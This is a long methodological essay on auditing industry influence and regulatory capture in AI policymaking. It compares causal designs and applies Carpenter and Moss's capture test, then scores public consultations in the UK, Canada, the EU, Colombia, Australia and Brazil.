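An official who does what a group wants may have agreed with it all along. Suppose a state senator campaigns on a promise to ban chatbots that pose as therapists, then introduces a bill to do it. A psychologists' association writes in support and the bill passes. The association got what it asked for, but the senator would have introduced the same bill without the letter. An official may also side with a company to represent voters, such as constituents who work there. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists representation among the explanations that few studies of capture have ruled out.

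Groups also adjust their requests to what they think they can get. A union might want to ban software that dismisses workers, but expect the legislature to accept at most a requirement to notify workers about it. If the union asks only for the notification requirement and gets it, its success rate is 100 per cent. Another union that asks for the ban, the notification requirement and a right of appeal, and gets only the notification requirement, scores 33 per cent, even though the resulting law is the same.

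Sometimes an outside event persuades everyone. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. Anyone who had asked for that ruling got it, but the fake call, rather than their request, may have persuaded the commission.

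The strongest influence may keep an issue from coming up at all, leaving no provision to compare with anyone's requests. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports an AI ethics researcher's view that a heavy focus on generating text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. A legislature might, for example, write a bill about chatbots and never consider police software. That alone doesn't prove influence, since legislatures ignore most subjects for lack of time. An auditor can look for places where the issue did come up, such as an early draft or another state's bill, and find out who objected to it there.

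### Designs that come closer to the cause

Nobody can observe the rule that an agency would have written without a particular letter, so researchers need a stand-in for it.

An auditor could compare the provisions that a group asked the agency to change with the provisions in the same rule that the group left alone. The agency, the president and the political climate are the same for both, so they can't explain a difference. This design needs a rule with many provisions, and a record of the direction of every request and every change. Its weakness is that groups choose which provisions to contest. If a company's lawyers contest only the badly drafted clauses, the agency might have rewritten those clauses anyway.

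Researchers can also study change over time, comparing a place where lobbying began with a similar place where it didn't. Suppose AI companies open lobbying offices in one state but not in its neighbour. The researchers count how many duties the average AI bill places on developers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with new lobbying offices | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Neighbouring state | 9 | 8 | −1 |

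Bills became lighter in both states, perhaps because the national mood changed. They lost four duties on average in the state where the companies lobbied and one in the neighbouring state, so the estimated effect of the lobbying is three fewer duties per bill. That estimate is correct only if bills in the first state would have lost one duty without the lobbying. Several years of earlier figures would help to check whether the two states had been moving together. The researchers also need to know why the companies picked that state. If the companies chose it because a new governor had promised lighter rules, the governor may be responsible for the whole difference.

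A natural experiment can separate influence from mere agreement because chance, or an unrelated event, decides who takes part. For example, a government website might fail in the last two days of some comment periods, shutting out groups that file at the deadline. Researchers would need many such cases, and would have to be sure that the failures affected the rules in no other way.

A committee could run an experiment by drawing lots among qualified applicants for a few witness seats. If testifying raised the chance that the committee adopts an applicant's main recommendation from 10 to 20 per cent, a study would need about 200 applicants who testified and 200 who did not to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so it would have to combine many hearings.

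Process tracing suits a single decision. The researcher reconstructs it from dated drafts, memos and emails, looking for evidence that would be likely if a letter mattered and unlikely if it didn't:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the letter mattered ÷ chance if it did not)

Take the seller of scan-reading software that asked for 15 days to report malfunctions and got them. Suppose the auditor begins by giving the letter a 30 per cent chance of having caused the change, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Here is how three pieces of evidence, each taken alone, would alter that estimate:

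| Evidence | Chance if the letter mattered | Chance if it did not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of a meeting between the seller and officials | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| A staff memo that recommends 15 days and cites the seller's data | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| A staff memo that recommends 15 days and predates any contact with the seller | 2% | 20% | 4% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are the auditor's judgements, which others may dispute. But the meeting log would be weak evidence for most reasonable percentages, because companies with a lot at stake usually meet officials whether or not they change anything. The memos are much more useful but much harder to get, and tend to come out through freedom of information requests, lawsuits or leaks.

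Interviews can cover decisions that nobody wrote down. The most useful question to ask an official is what the office had planned to do before it heard from the company. Officials tend to understate a company's influence because they like to think they made up their own minds, while lobbyists tend to overstate it to impress clients. The researcher should therefore talk to people on several sides and check their accounts against dated documents.

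Candid documents also need careful interpretation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railways. Olney expected the new commission to come to share the railways' point of view. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that companies captured even the earliest national regulators in the United States. A lobbyist's email predicting that a new AI office will be friendly would have the same weakness.

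### How far published studies have got

Most research on comments and rules has shown agreement or association. Tran and colleagues conclude from earlier work that computational studies of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. When Fan and Yao looked within individual rules, the link between comments and revisions shrank and became inconclusive.

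Two studies of companies come closer to showing causation. Libgober compared companies that had met Federal Reserve officials with their most similar competitors, and Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of a company and a non-profit with the same pair in other years. Both designs rule out some rival explanations, but neither study could randomize who sought a meeting or made a donation.

Research on AI policy is further behind. The studies described so far have mainly compared topics, counted citations or collected opinions, and none uses a natural experiment. Corporate Europe Observatory's work on the EU AI Act comes nearest to process tracing because it draws on internal documents. But the organisation is a campaign group, so its account needs checking against the records and recollections of the officials involved.

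### Carpenter's test for capture

A company can influence a rule without capturing it. Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only if the industry's own intent and action have "consistently or repeatedly directed" it away from the public interest. To establish this, a researcher has to:

1. State what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
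2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring this about, that it intended to, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry gained from a rule doesn't prove capture. The economist George Stigler, whose work in the 1970s shaped the study of capture, argued that researchers could infer a rule's purpose from who won and who lost. But Roger Noll, also an economist, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will find some. A law requiring $1 million of safety tests would favour large AI developers over small ones even if every large developer had fought it. Motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss compare relying on motive to a murder case in which witnesses saw the victim arguing with his son, which would justify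 investigating the son but not convicting him.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as the standard. An agency that departs from a statute's purpose under industry pressure might then count as captured. This works less well where the legislature hasn't yet decided what it wants, as in much of US AI policy. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

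The requirement of intent is the most debatable. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases of capture, but defend it because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until it was abolished, is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard. Even there, they consider the proof of action and intent incomplete.

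Their test also excludes some cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. The test covers it only if companies deliberately set out to create that outlook and it harmed the public. Under Wei and colleagues' looser definition, a policy outcome against the public interest is capture if it results from industry influence, whatever the companies intended. Auditors should state which definition they use, because the same facts could be capture under only one of them.

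### Trying the test on the EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a good test case because its successive drafts are public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* as an example of officials weakening AI rules, saying that each stage of drafting diluted the code until its human rights protections became optional.

| Part of the test | What the record supplies | What is missing |
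|---|---|---|
| Public interest | The AI Act's stated purpose, which includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights | A way to weigh this against the Act's other stated aim of promoting the use of AI |
| Shift away from it | Successive drafts of the code | Evidence that the change left people less well protected |
| Industry action | Meta's paper attacking the second draft, and other lobbying | Evidence that the drafters changed the text because of it |
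| Industry intent | Companies' stated objections | Evidence that they knowingly pushed against the public interest |

The record is strongest on the first two parts. Under the AI Act, the systemic risks of the most capable models include serious harm to fundamental rights, so making protections for those rights optional looks like a move away from the Act. A defender of the change could reply that developers should concentrate on a few severe dangers and that other EU laws already cover discrimination and privacy. An auditor would have to answer these arguments before calling the change a loss to the public.

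If the protections first became optional in the third draft, that timing would fit the theory that Meta's paper had an effect. It would also fit other explanations, such as pressure from the US government or the drafters' wish to get more companies to sign. The best way to tell them apart would be to interview the 13 experts who led the drafting and find out who first proposed the change and why.

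The evidence is weakest on intent. A company would complain of "regulatory overreach", as Meta did, whether it sincerely thought the rules were bad for everyone or only wanted to save money. Internal company documents might settle the question, but it took lawsuits to bring out many of the tobacco industry's.

On this evidence, an auditor could report that the text moved in a direction some companies wanted, but not that capture had occurred. Even full proof of influence on one provision would not show that anyone had steered the rules "consistently or repeatedly".

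### Asking experts how industry exerts influence

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, research and civil society, plus three people from the EU and one from Britain. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two other researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

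| Channel | Interviews naming it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers as the people who really understand AI |
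| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting leads the list and is the form of influence that comparing drafts is most likely to miss. A think tank policy executive said the period before anyone drafts a law may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the mechanism behind Wagner's theory of information capture.

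Most interviewees did not believe companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the level of industry influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it is used or how well it works. Showing people a list may have prompted them to name channels they would not have thought of, and nobody from the leading AI companies took part to give another account. The interviews took place before the AI Action Plan and the final code of practice, so the ranking may have changed.

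It is hard to infer influence from access. One expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first Insight Forum. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft was one of the largest companies in AI and might have got both places anyway.

### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" from earlier research and weekly discussions among seven experts, then looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements.

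The study found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading or disputing existing laws. Forty-nine articles also contained a narrative that justified the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

Most of the mechanisms are things companies do, such as lobbying, sponsoring events and complaining in public about unfair rules, and several are ordinary politics. Finding one in an article is evidence of action, which is only part of Carpenter's third requirement. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore rests mostly on other evidence and on their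 judgement of the stakes.

The category for governments that adopt industry's framing has the same problem as a match between a letter and a rule, because neither distinguishes influence from agreement. In eight articles, the category appeared alongside the argument that competitiveness should come first. A minister who makes that argument may have learned it from a company or believed it for 20 years.

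The results also depend on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. Much of the gap is probably because the researchers built their collection partly around such stories. News coverage is also biased towards public events such as copyright lawsuits over meetings that usually stay private, which could be one reason why evading the law ranked so high.

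At first, the two readers chose the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, shared at least one for 44, and had none in common for 35. Some of the disagreement came from fine distinctions, such as whether a company had disregarded a law or misinterpreted it. The researchers dropped labels the readers could not agree on, which makes the final list more defensible. Another team starting from the same articles might still produce very different totals, so the study is more useful as a checklist of what to investigate than as a measure of how common capture is.

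### When industry input isn't capture

Wei and colleagues say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially in AI, where governments lack technical expertise. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. When officials change a rule after hearing such testimony, a useful check is whether an expert with no stake in the outcome, given the same evidence, would have made the same change.

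Companies also disagree with each other, as Meta and Anthropic did over export controls in their comments on the AI Action Plan. An auditor could have found a company that got its way whatever the government decided. To avoid this, the auditor should name the companies and their requests before looking at the outcome, and should treat "the industry" as a single participant only if its members agreed.

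Other organised groups also have interests in AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI could threaten the interests of schools, health care providers, lawyers and media companies, among others, and so give them reason to press a central regulator for protection. AI safety advocates also lobby, brief senators and fund election campaigns. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions or activists can capture a rule if they value one outcome, such as safety, more than the public does. An audit should therefore test a safety group that wins a licensing requirement in the same way as a company that wins an exemption.

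Accusations of capture can themselves be a lobbying tactic. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents, Yackee (2022) argues that groups are more likely to call a process captured when they have lost. In AI policy, Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that warn about capture are sincere, because the warnings seem to serve the companies' own interests.

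People who agree that industry has too much influence can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any new technology rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on long-standing general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. Carpenter and Moss think such arguments are often too hasty, because a rule that industry has weakened may still be better than no rule. Suppose an AI safety law would bring benefits worth $100 million a year at a cost of $40 million. If lobbying cuts the benefits to $70 million and the cost stays the same, the public is still $30 million a year better off than without the law, which Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. If lobbying cuts the benefits to $30 million, the law does more harm than good, which they call strong capture, and the public would be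 better off repealing or replacing it.

They add that companies can capture policy by getting rules removed or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. Repealing the weakened law in the first example would cost the public $30 million a year. If AI companies had knowingly lobbied for the repeal against the public interest, the repeal could itself be capture.

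## Running the same audit in several countries

Researchers developed most of these methods on American records, where one docket usually holds a draft rule, a final rule and comments with the senders' names. Few other governments supply all three. Some never ask commenters whom they represent, and others do much of their consulting in workshops or amend the text in closed meetings. An auditor has to find out what is missing from each country's record before comparing percentages between countries.

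### Australia, Colombia and the United States

Aaronson and Moreno asked the same five questions about the American and Australian consultations, whose counts appear above, and about one in Colombia:

1. How and when did the government ask for comments?
2. Who replied?
3. What background material did officials provide?
4. Did they try to reach a broad cross-section of the public?
5. Did the government show how it used the replies?

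| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | 5 weeks | 8 days | 9 weeks |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Replies per million people | about 1 | about 1.4 | about 19 |
| Background material | 9 questions with 52 sub-questions | A draft roadmap that was hard to find | A discussion paper with related documents |
| Account of how officials used the replies | None beyond general remarks | A general statement | A report that answers some submissions |

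In all three countries, far less than 1 per cent of the population replied. Colombia received the fewest replies but slightly more per person than the US, even though the US consultation lasted more than four times as long.

Colombia's science ministry consulted in early 2024 on a roadmap for adopting AI ethically. It released the draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent reported difficulty finding the draft. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline.

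The ministry's online form collected each person's ethnicity, disability status and sex, but made it hard to match comments to organisations. Of the 73 replies, 42 (57.5 per cent) came from academia, 18 from the private sector, eight from public bodies and three from civil society organisations. Aaronson and Moreno label the 18 "private sector/unions", so readers can't use the figure to compare employers with workers. Asking whether each person was writing for an organisation, and which one, would have avoided most of these problems.

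The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the replies and incorporated relevant contributions. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content, and they did not identify any change that came from a comment. Both versions exist, so an auditor could determine whether the comments changed the text by comparing the versions one provision at a time and checking each difference against the 73 replies.

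Aaronson and Moreno also rated the three governments on a scale adapted from the International Association for Public Participation. All three scored the same, for informing, consulting and acknowledging the public without being "responsive", even though the paper's evidence shows a difference between Australia and the United States. Australia's interim response addressed suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an anonymous individual and an insurers' association, and the government set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. The American official in charge said only that the agency had "listened to concerns". A scale for comparing countries needs more steps than this one, or at least a separate score for explaining decisions.

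A study limited to governments that publish the comments they receive will miss faults in less open governments. Aaronson and Moreno picked these three countries partly because they published their comments, and mention Canada as a government that did not.

### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the UK government asked whether AI developers should be able to train models on copyright works without permission. It received 11,520 replies, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online form:

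| Option | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow copying for training unless the right holder opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow copying for training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference stated | 1.5% |

More than 3,000 replies used template letters or survey answers that interested groups had distributed. The progress statement calls this just under a third, although 3,000 is 26 per cent of all replies and 30 per cent of the online ones. Even if all 3,000 came through the online form and backed licensing, removing them would lower support for licensing only from 88 per cent to about 83 per cent. The 88 per cent still isn't an estimate of public opinion, because creators had a strong reason to reply and most other people had none.

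In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for an opt-out and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the reforms would work. Preference attainment can show who gained. The auditor arranges the four options from strictest to loosest (licences always, no change, opt-out, free copying), treats the steps between them as equal, and scores the government's original preference and its current position, which for now is no change:

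| Supporters of | Score in December 2024 | Score in March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in all cases | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| No change | 0.67 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Opt-out | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Free copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The outcome moved from two steps away from the right holders' position to one, though right holders may not have caused the shift. The government cites the strong views in the consultation as a reason for changing its mind, which is better evidence of influence than a match between the outcome and their position. But it also cites gaps in the economic evidence and developments abroad, and Parliament was debating the same question while the consultation was open. The scores are provisional because the government has not ruled out another kind of exception.

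Scoring the issue as one choice also leaves out the other requests. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on, and the creative industries wanted a law to require it. The government instead proposed to develop best practice with industry and keep watching other countries' rules. Most people who answered the question on computer-generated works wanted to end copyright protection for works that AI creates alone, and the government proposes to do so. So far, right holders have won one request and part of another, but no new legal duty on developers.

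A coder reading these replies has to record whether each respondent wants stricter or looser rules, as well as whether they support the proposal. Musicians and publishers opposed the opt-out, but so did some AI and research groups, which thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries. Counting them together would make the two camps look like allies.

After the consultation, ministers held three roundtables in 2025, and officials set up four technical working groups with more than 50 members in total. The progress statement lists the members' sectors, including music, publishing, film, academia and AI development, but not how many seats each sector had. Members could discuss practical details with officials, while people who filled in the online form could not, so an audit of only the 11,520 replies would probably miss much of the industry's access. The House of Lords' communications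 committee held its own inquiry, and its witness list and written evidence are a second public record to compare with the consultation replies.

The government promised that people would read every reply without using AI, and about 80 officials did so. They checked one another's work for consistency, but the progress statement gives no figure for how often two readers agreed.

### Canada's AI strategy

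Canada's industry department, ISED, held a 30-day consultation "sprint" in October 2025 and used language models to analyse the results. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 participants gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions. About 300 more submissions arrived outside the form. The AI minister also chose a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

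Individuals made up 83 per cent of participants, and people replying for organisations made up 17 per cent. Only 1,860 gave their organisation's sector. *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, ISED's web page introducing the results, mentions the 11,000 participants and then reports that 35 per cent represented information technology. That is 35 per cent of the 1,860, or 645 people, which is less than 6 per cent of all participants. Some respondents evidently chose more than one sector, since the counts add up to 2,773. The list also mixes industries with "SME", which is a company size, and a technology workers' union could have ticked the same box as a technology company.

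When a separate question asked people to describe themselves, 19 per cent said they were business representatives and 3 per cent said they represented industry associations. Together that is 22 per cent, more than the 17 per cent who replied for any organisation, so some business people must have replied as individuals. An auditor would have to decide whether a company director who answers as an individual counts as industry, and apply the same rule in every country.

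Language is another likely source of imbalance. Among the 3,132 respondents who gave a location, 7.6 per cent were in Quebec, which is mostly French-speaking and has about 22 per cent of Canada's population, so the representation ratio is about 0.35. The form may have reached fewer French speakers, or fewer of them may have given a location. Searching the answers for English keywords would widen the gap, because it would miss answers written in French.

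ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. People reviewed the results at several stages, and the system categorised at least 90 per cent of answers correctly, so up to about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers could be in the wrong category. ISED gives no breakdown by type of respondent, so nobody can tell whether the errors were concentrated in one group's answers. Mahajan's finding that the official summaries covered critical submissions worst suggests they may have been.

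Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that ISED's summary of the 32 expert reports smoothed over disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies, yet the summary treated trust as a settled goal. However, Geist used two chatbots and asked them specifically for areas of disagreement, whereas ISED had asked its models for common themes, so some of the difference probably comes from the question. Someone could settle this in a few days by reading the reports.

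*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords because ISED had not said how many people held each view. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. The article counted words such as "privacy" and "ethical" as language about harms, so its method would treat someone who thought privacy fears were exaggerated as worried about privacy. The similar percentages are good evidence that both subjects were prominent, but not that the public was evenly split.

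Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* describes an open letter from civil society organisations that objected to the short deadline, the make-up of the task force and the wording of the survey. The organisations boycotted the consultation and set up their own "People's Consultation on AI", which accepted submissions until March 2026. A researcher who counted only the official replies would miss these groups' interest in the issue.

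In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the minister writes that the strategy reflects the voices of those who took part. The government promises free training in AI skills, new privacy and online safety laws, and more computing power under Canadian control, all of which respondents had asked for. It also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, although many respondents had urged caution about adopting AI too early. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, writes that the strategy gives few timelines or details.

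An auditor can't measure responsiveness here by comparing drafts, because the government published none. Matching topics would also prove little, as with the American AI Action Plan, because officials chose the consultation's eight themes beforehand.

### The EU's changes to its AI Act

The EU publishes more drafts than most governments, but member states negotiate many of the changes between drafts in private. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches work on its future 'omnibus' legislation* reports that on 16 September 2025 the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws. The Commission published its proposals nine weeks later, on 19 November.

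The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation for member states, lists the other channels: three public consultations, "implementation dialogues", "reality checks" and a panel of small and medium-sized companies. It lists no equivalent panel for workers or for people whom AI systems assess. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) has an annex of about 40 pages on these consultations, and attributes the choice of amendments to them and to two commissioners' dialogues. An auditor should record each channel separately, since a company could appear in all of them and a charity in only one.

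The proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties shows how to measure a concession made before the draft. The Commission proposed moving the start date for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to no later than December 2027, a delay of up to 16 months. For AI inside regulated products, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to no later than August 2028, a delay of up to 12 months. The company heads who wrote in July 2025 had asked for a two-year pause, so the proposal gave them up to two-thirds of it for the first group and half for the second. The Commission gave its own reason for the delay, saying that technical standards and national authorities were running late.

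The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where member states negotiate. In February 2026, the government chairing the Council gave the others eight days to comment on its second compromise text, and twenty-one did (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). The Council marked the comments for restricted circulation, but the document is now on its website. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually reach the final compromises in closed talks.

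*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the final law, Regulation 2026/1744, revised the timetable for several high-risk duties. To find out who shaped it, an auditor would compare the original Act, the proposal, each compromise text and the final law. The auditor can then run governments' comments through the same text-reuse software as companies' position papers.

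### Public questions at Brazilian hearings

Anyone in Brazil can propose questions for witnesses at Senate hearings through a website or a free phone line. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a US House subcommittee by Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, reports 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024. The average rose from about 84 to 157 questions per hearing. Senate staff sort the questions and pass the most relevant to the committee chair, who decides which to use.

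These totals cover every subject, so for AI the auditor would pick out the hearings on the general AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. Comparing the questions the public submitted with those senators asked would show which concerns the chair let through. The auditor couldn't make that comparison from American witness lists.

Noveck adds that senators responded to roughly 90 per cent of the questions. That would be about 141 answers per hearing, or one every 51 seconds in a two-hour hearing. The figure may describe something else, such as the share of hearings at which senators used a public question, so an auditor should check it against transcripts.

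The portal is open to everyone, but staff also notify people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects. Noveck reports that this increases participation three- to fourfold. An auditor would therefore need the notification lists as well as the questions. If staff notified mostly software developers about an AI hearing, a large share of questions from developers would partly reflect who was invited.

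### A common audit, in order

The steps below would work in any of these countries, although some would produce a gap in the record instead of a number.

1. **Register the channels.** List every way of taking part, from the online form to the private roundtable, with its dates, its rules of entry and the records it left. Include boycotts and rival consultations. Prabhakar and colleagues fix a cut-off date for their comparison of eight jurisdictions' AI policies and record what they searched for and could not find. An audit of participation should do both.
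2. **Use one set of participant types.** Start with narrow ones, such as AI developer, other company, trade association, union, university, think tank, advocacy group, public body, individual and unknown. Keep each government's own label in a second column, so that other researchers can see how "private sector/unions" became "unknown".
3. **Apply the same two baselines.** One should be the people the rule affects and the other the organisations already active on the subject. Canada's lobbying register includes companies' own staff, while Britain's covers only consultants, so the second baseline needs a list from another source in Britain.
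4. **Validate a sample in each language.** Suppose a model labels 900 English replies with 95 per cent accuracy and 100 French ones with 70 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 per cent, which would pass a 90 per cent test while getting almost a third of the French replies wrong.
5. **Track provisions.** Follow each one from the earliest public text to the last. Every judgement should have a quotation beside it, as in the method Bertaglia and colleagues used for topics. Where no draft exists, compare the outcome with the government's earlier speeches and orders, and report the result separately.
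6. **Link lobbying data.** Match meetings, registers and workshop attendance to the same list of names. Write "no recorded contact" where the country keeps no log.
7. **Publish the code.** Include the codebook, prompts, model versions and labels, with private individuals' names removed.

Teams in different countries should also code one shared batch of about 100 replies in translation. If the British team files professional bodies under "civil society" and the Canadian team files them under "trade association", an apparent difference between the two countries may only reflect how the teams coded the replies.

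### A scorecard for the UK and Canada

This scorecard uses the governments' published totals and reports. An auditor with the individual replies could fill some of the gaps.

| Item | UK: copyright and AI | Canada: AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Open consultation, 3 roundtables, 4 working groups, parliamentary meetings, Lords inquiry | Online form, about 300 other submissions, 28-member task force |
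| Time open to the public | 70 days | 31 days |
| Participants in the open channel | 11,520 replies | Over 11,300 people and organisations |
| Industry's share | Cannot be scored: sectors named but not counted | 22% by self-description; share of organisations unknown |
| Ratio to people affected | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored for industry; about 0.35 for Quebec |
| Ratio to active organisations | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored until someone matches names to the lobbying register |
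| Replies using templates | Over 3,000 (about 26%) | Cannot be scored: no figure |
| Check on coding | All read by people; no agreement rate | At least 90% correct; no breakdown by group or language |
| Change in the text | Preferred option dropped; no licensing duty added | Cannot be scored: no draft |
| Reasons for the outcome | Specific, with several causes named | General statement that the strategy reflects the replies |
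| Meetings linked to requests | Cannot be scored: seats by sector missing | Cannot be scored without meeting records |

The UK record documents outcomes better, while the Canadian record documents participants better. British officials set out options, counted support for each and explained why they abandoned the one they preferred. Canada published the individual answers and expert reports, so outsiders can recount them, but they can't trace its strategy to particular requests. Neither record supports a claim that industry was over-represented, because most of the data that would show it is missing.

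### Labour, staff and records

This estimate is for one consultation with about 1,000 replies from organisations, 10,000 from individuals and 200 provisions. It assumes that software does the first round of labelling and that two people check each sampled item.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find channels and request missing records | Two weeks for one person | 80 |
| Code participant types | 300 names at 5 minutes, plus 30 hours on the codebook | 80 |
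| Code requests | 300 organisations' letters at 30 minutes | 300 |
| Code short replies | 500 at 3 minutes | 50 |
| Track provisions | 200 at 15 minutes | 100 |
| Match meetings and lobbying records | Three weeks for one person | 120 |
| Collect, clean and publish the data | Five weeks for one person | 200 |
| **Total** | | **930** |

Auditing one country would take one person about six months. Four countries would take a team of four about the same time, plus time for translation. The largest uncertainty is the wait for records, which can be longer than the coding.

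Reading every response would take far longer than reading a sample. Noveck cites a UK Cabinet Office estimate that 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses, or 400 per analyst per month. At that rate, one analyst would need 29 months to process the 11,520 copyright responses. A sample of 300 is enough to tell whether industry sent 30 or 50 per cent of the responses, but not whether it sent 42 or 45 per cent.

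A group of universities with one team in each country is probably best placed to run the audit, because its members would know the local language and the names of local organisations. A national audit office could demand records that academics can't get, but it might hesitate to judge whose interests a minister had served. Companies and campaign groups both have a stake in the result, so if either pays for the audit, the team should publish its baselines and codebook before anyone starts counting replies.

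Governments would have to publish more than most do now:

- each reply, with the number withheld and the reason
- the organisation the sender represents and, for consultants and law firms, the client
- the names and employers of people at roundtables and working groups
- every official version of the text, in a form that software can read
- for any summary that AI helped to write, the prompts, the model versions and the error rates for each group and language

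Privacy is a fair objection to the first item, especially for individuals who describe their health or their work. Officials could remove those people's names and still publish their replies and stakeholder types. The other items mostly concern organisations and officials.

### How a score could mislead

Governments could inflate a responsiveness score by padding their drafts with extreme provisions they never meant to keep. Suppose a ministry proposes 100 provisions and changes ten as commenters asked, a rate of 10 per cent. If it adds 20 padding provisions and drops them all after complaints, the rate rises to 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent, but the final rule is the same. Padding is hard to detect without earlier drafts or the ministry's emails.

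Combining a scorecard's categories into one number would be a mistake even if nobody cheated, because the ranking of countries can depend on the weights and would look more certain than any of the figures behind it. Suppose an auditor gives Canada 5 out of 5 for publishing replies and 1 for explaining its decisions, and gives Britain 2 and 4. With equal weights, both countries average 3. Counting publication twice puts Canada ahead by 3.7 to 2.7, and counting explanation twice puts Britain ahead by 3.3 to 2.3. Prabhakar and colleagues keep their categories separate for a similar reason, and their framework covers only what policies provide on paper.

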